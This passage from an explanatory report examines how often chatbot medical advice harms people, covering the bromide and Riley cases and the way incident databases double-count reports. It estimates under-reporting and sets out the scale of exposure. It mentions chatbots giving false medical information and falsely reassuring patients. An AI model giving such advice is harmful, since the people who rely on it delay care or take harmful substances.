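| False claims in the *Lancet Digital Health* study | Recorded | None, because it was a test |

In the bromide and Riley cases, two men who were confident in their own reading of the evidence came to serious harm after relying on a chatbot. Few such cases have been documented, and they are only partly explained. Many more chatbot errors have been recorded, but the records mostly do not show whether anyone acted on them.

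Lists of incidents blur this distinction. The OECD's monitor lists the bixonimania experiment as an AI incident or hazard in *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry labelled as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database groups several reports under the one bromide case, so counting reports would count the same man more than once.

Published cases can't give a rate of harm, because most harm would never become a published case. The patient has to fall ill, connect the illness with the chatbot and mention it, then a doctor has to write up the case and a journal has to accept it. Suppose 37% of harmed patients tell their clinician, the same share as the AI users in the rare-disease survey who had told theirs. Suppose also that doctors write up one such case in 200 and journals publish half of what they receive. One published case would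 then stand for about 1,080 harmed patients. If doctors wrote up one case in ten, it would stand for about 54.

Journals also prefer unusual cases. Bromism is rare, makes a striking story and can be confirmed by a laboratory test. A woman who put off having a breast lump examined because a chatbot reassured her might suffer more harm, but her record would show an ordinary late diagnosis.

A few cases also can't show how often serious harm occurs, because so many people are exposed. Live Science reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT medical questions every day. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed, that would be 40 people a day, or about 14,600 a year. An audit of 250 answers, like the one by Tiller and colleagues, would almost certainly include no such case.
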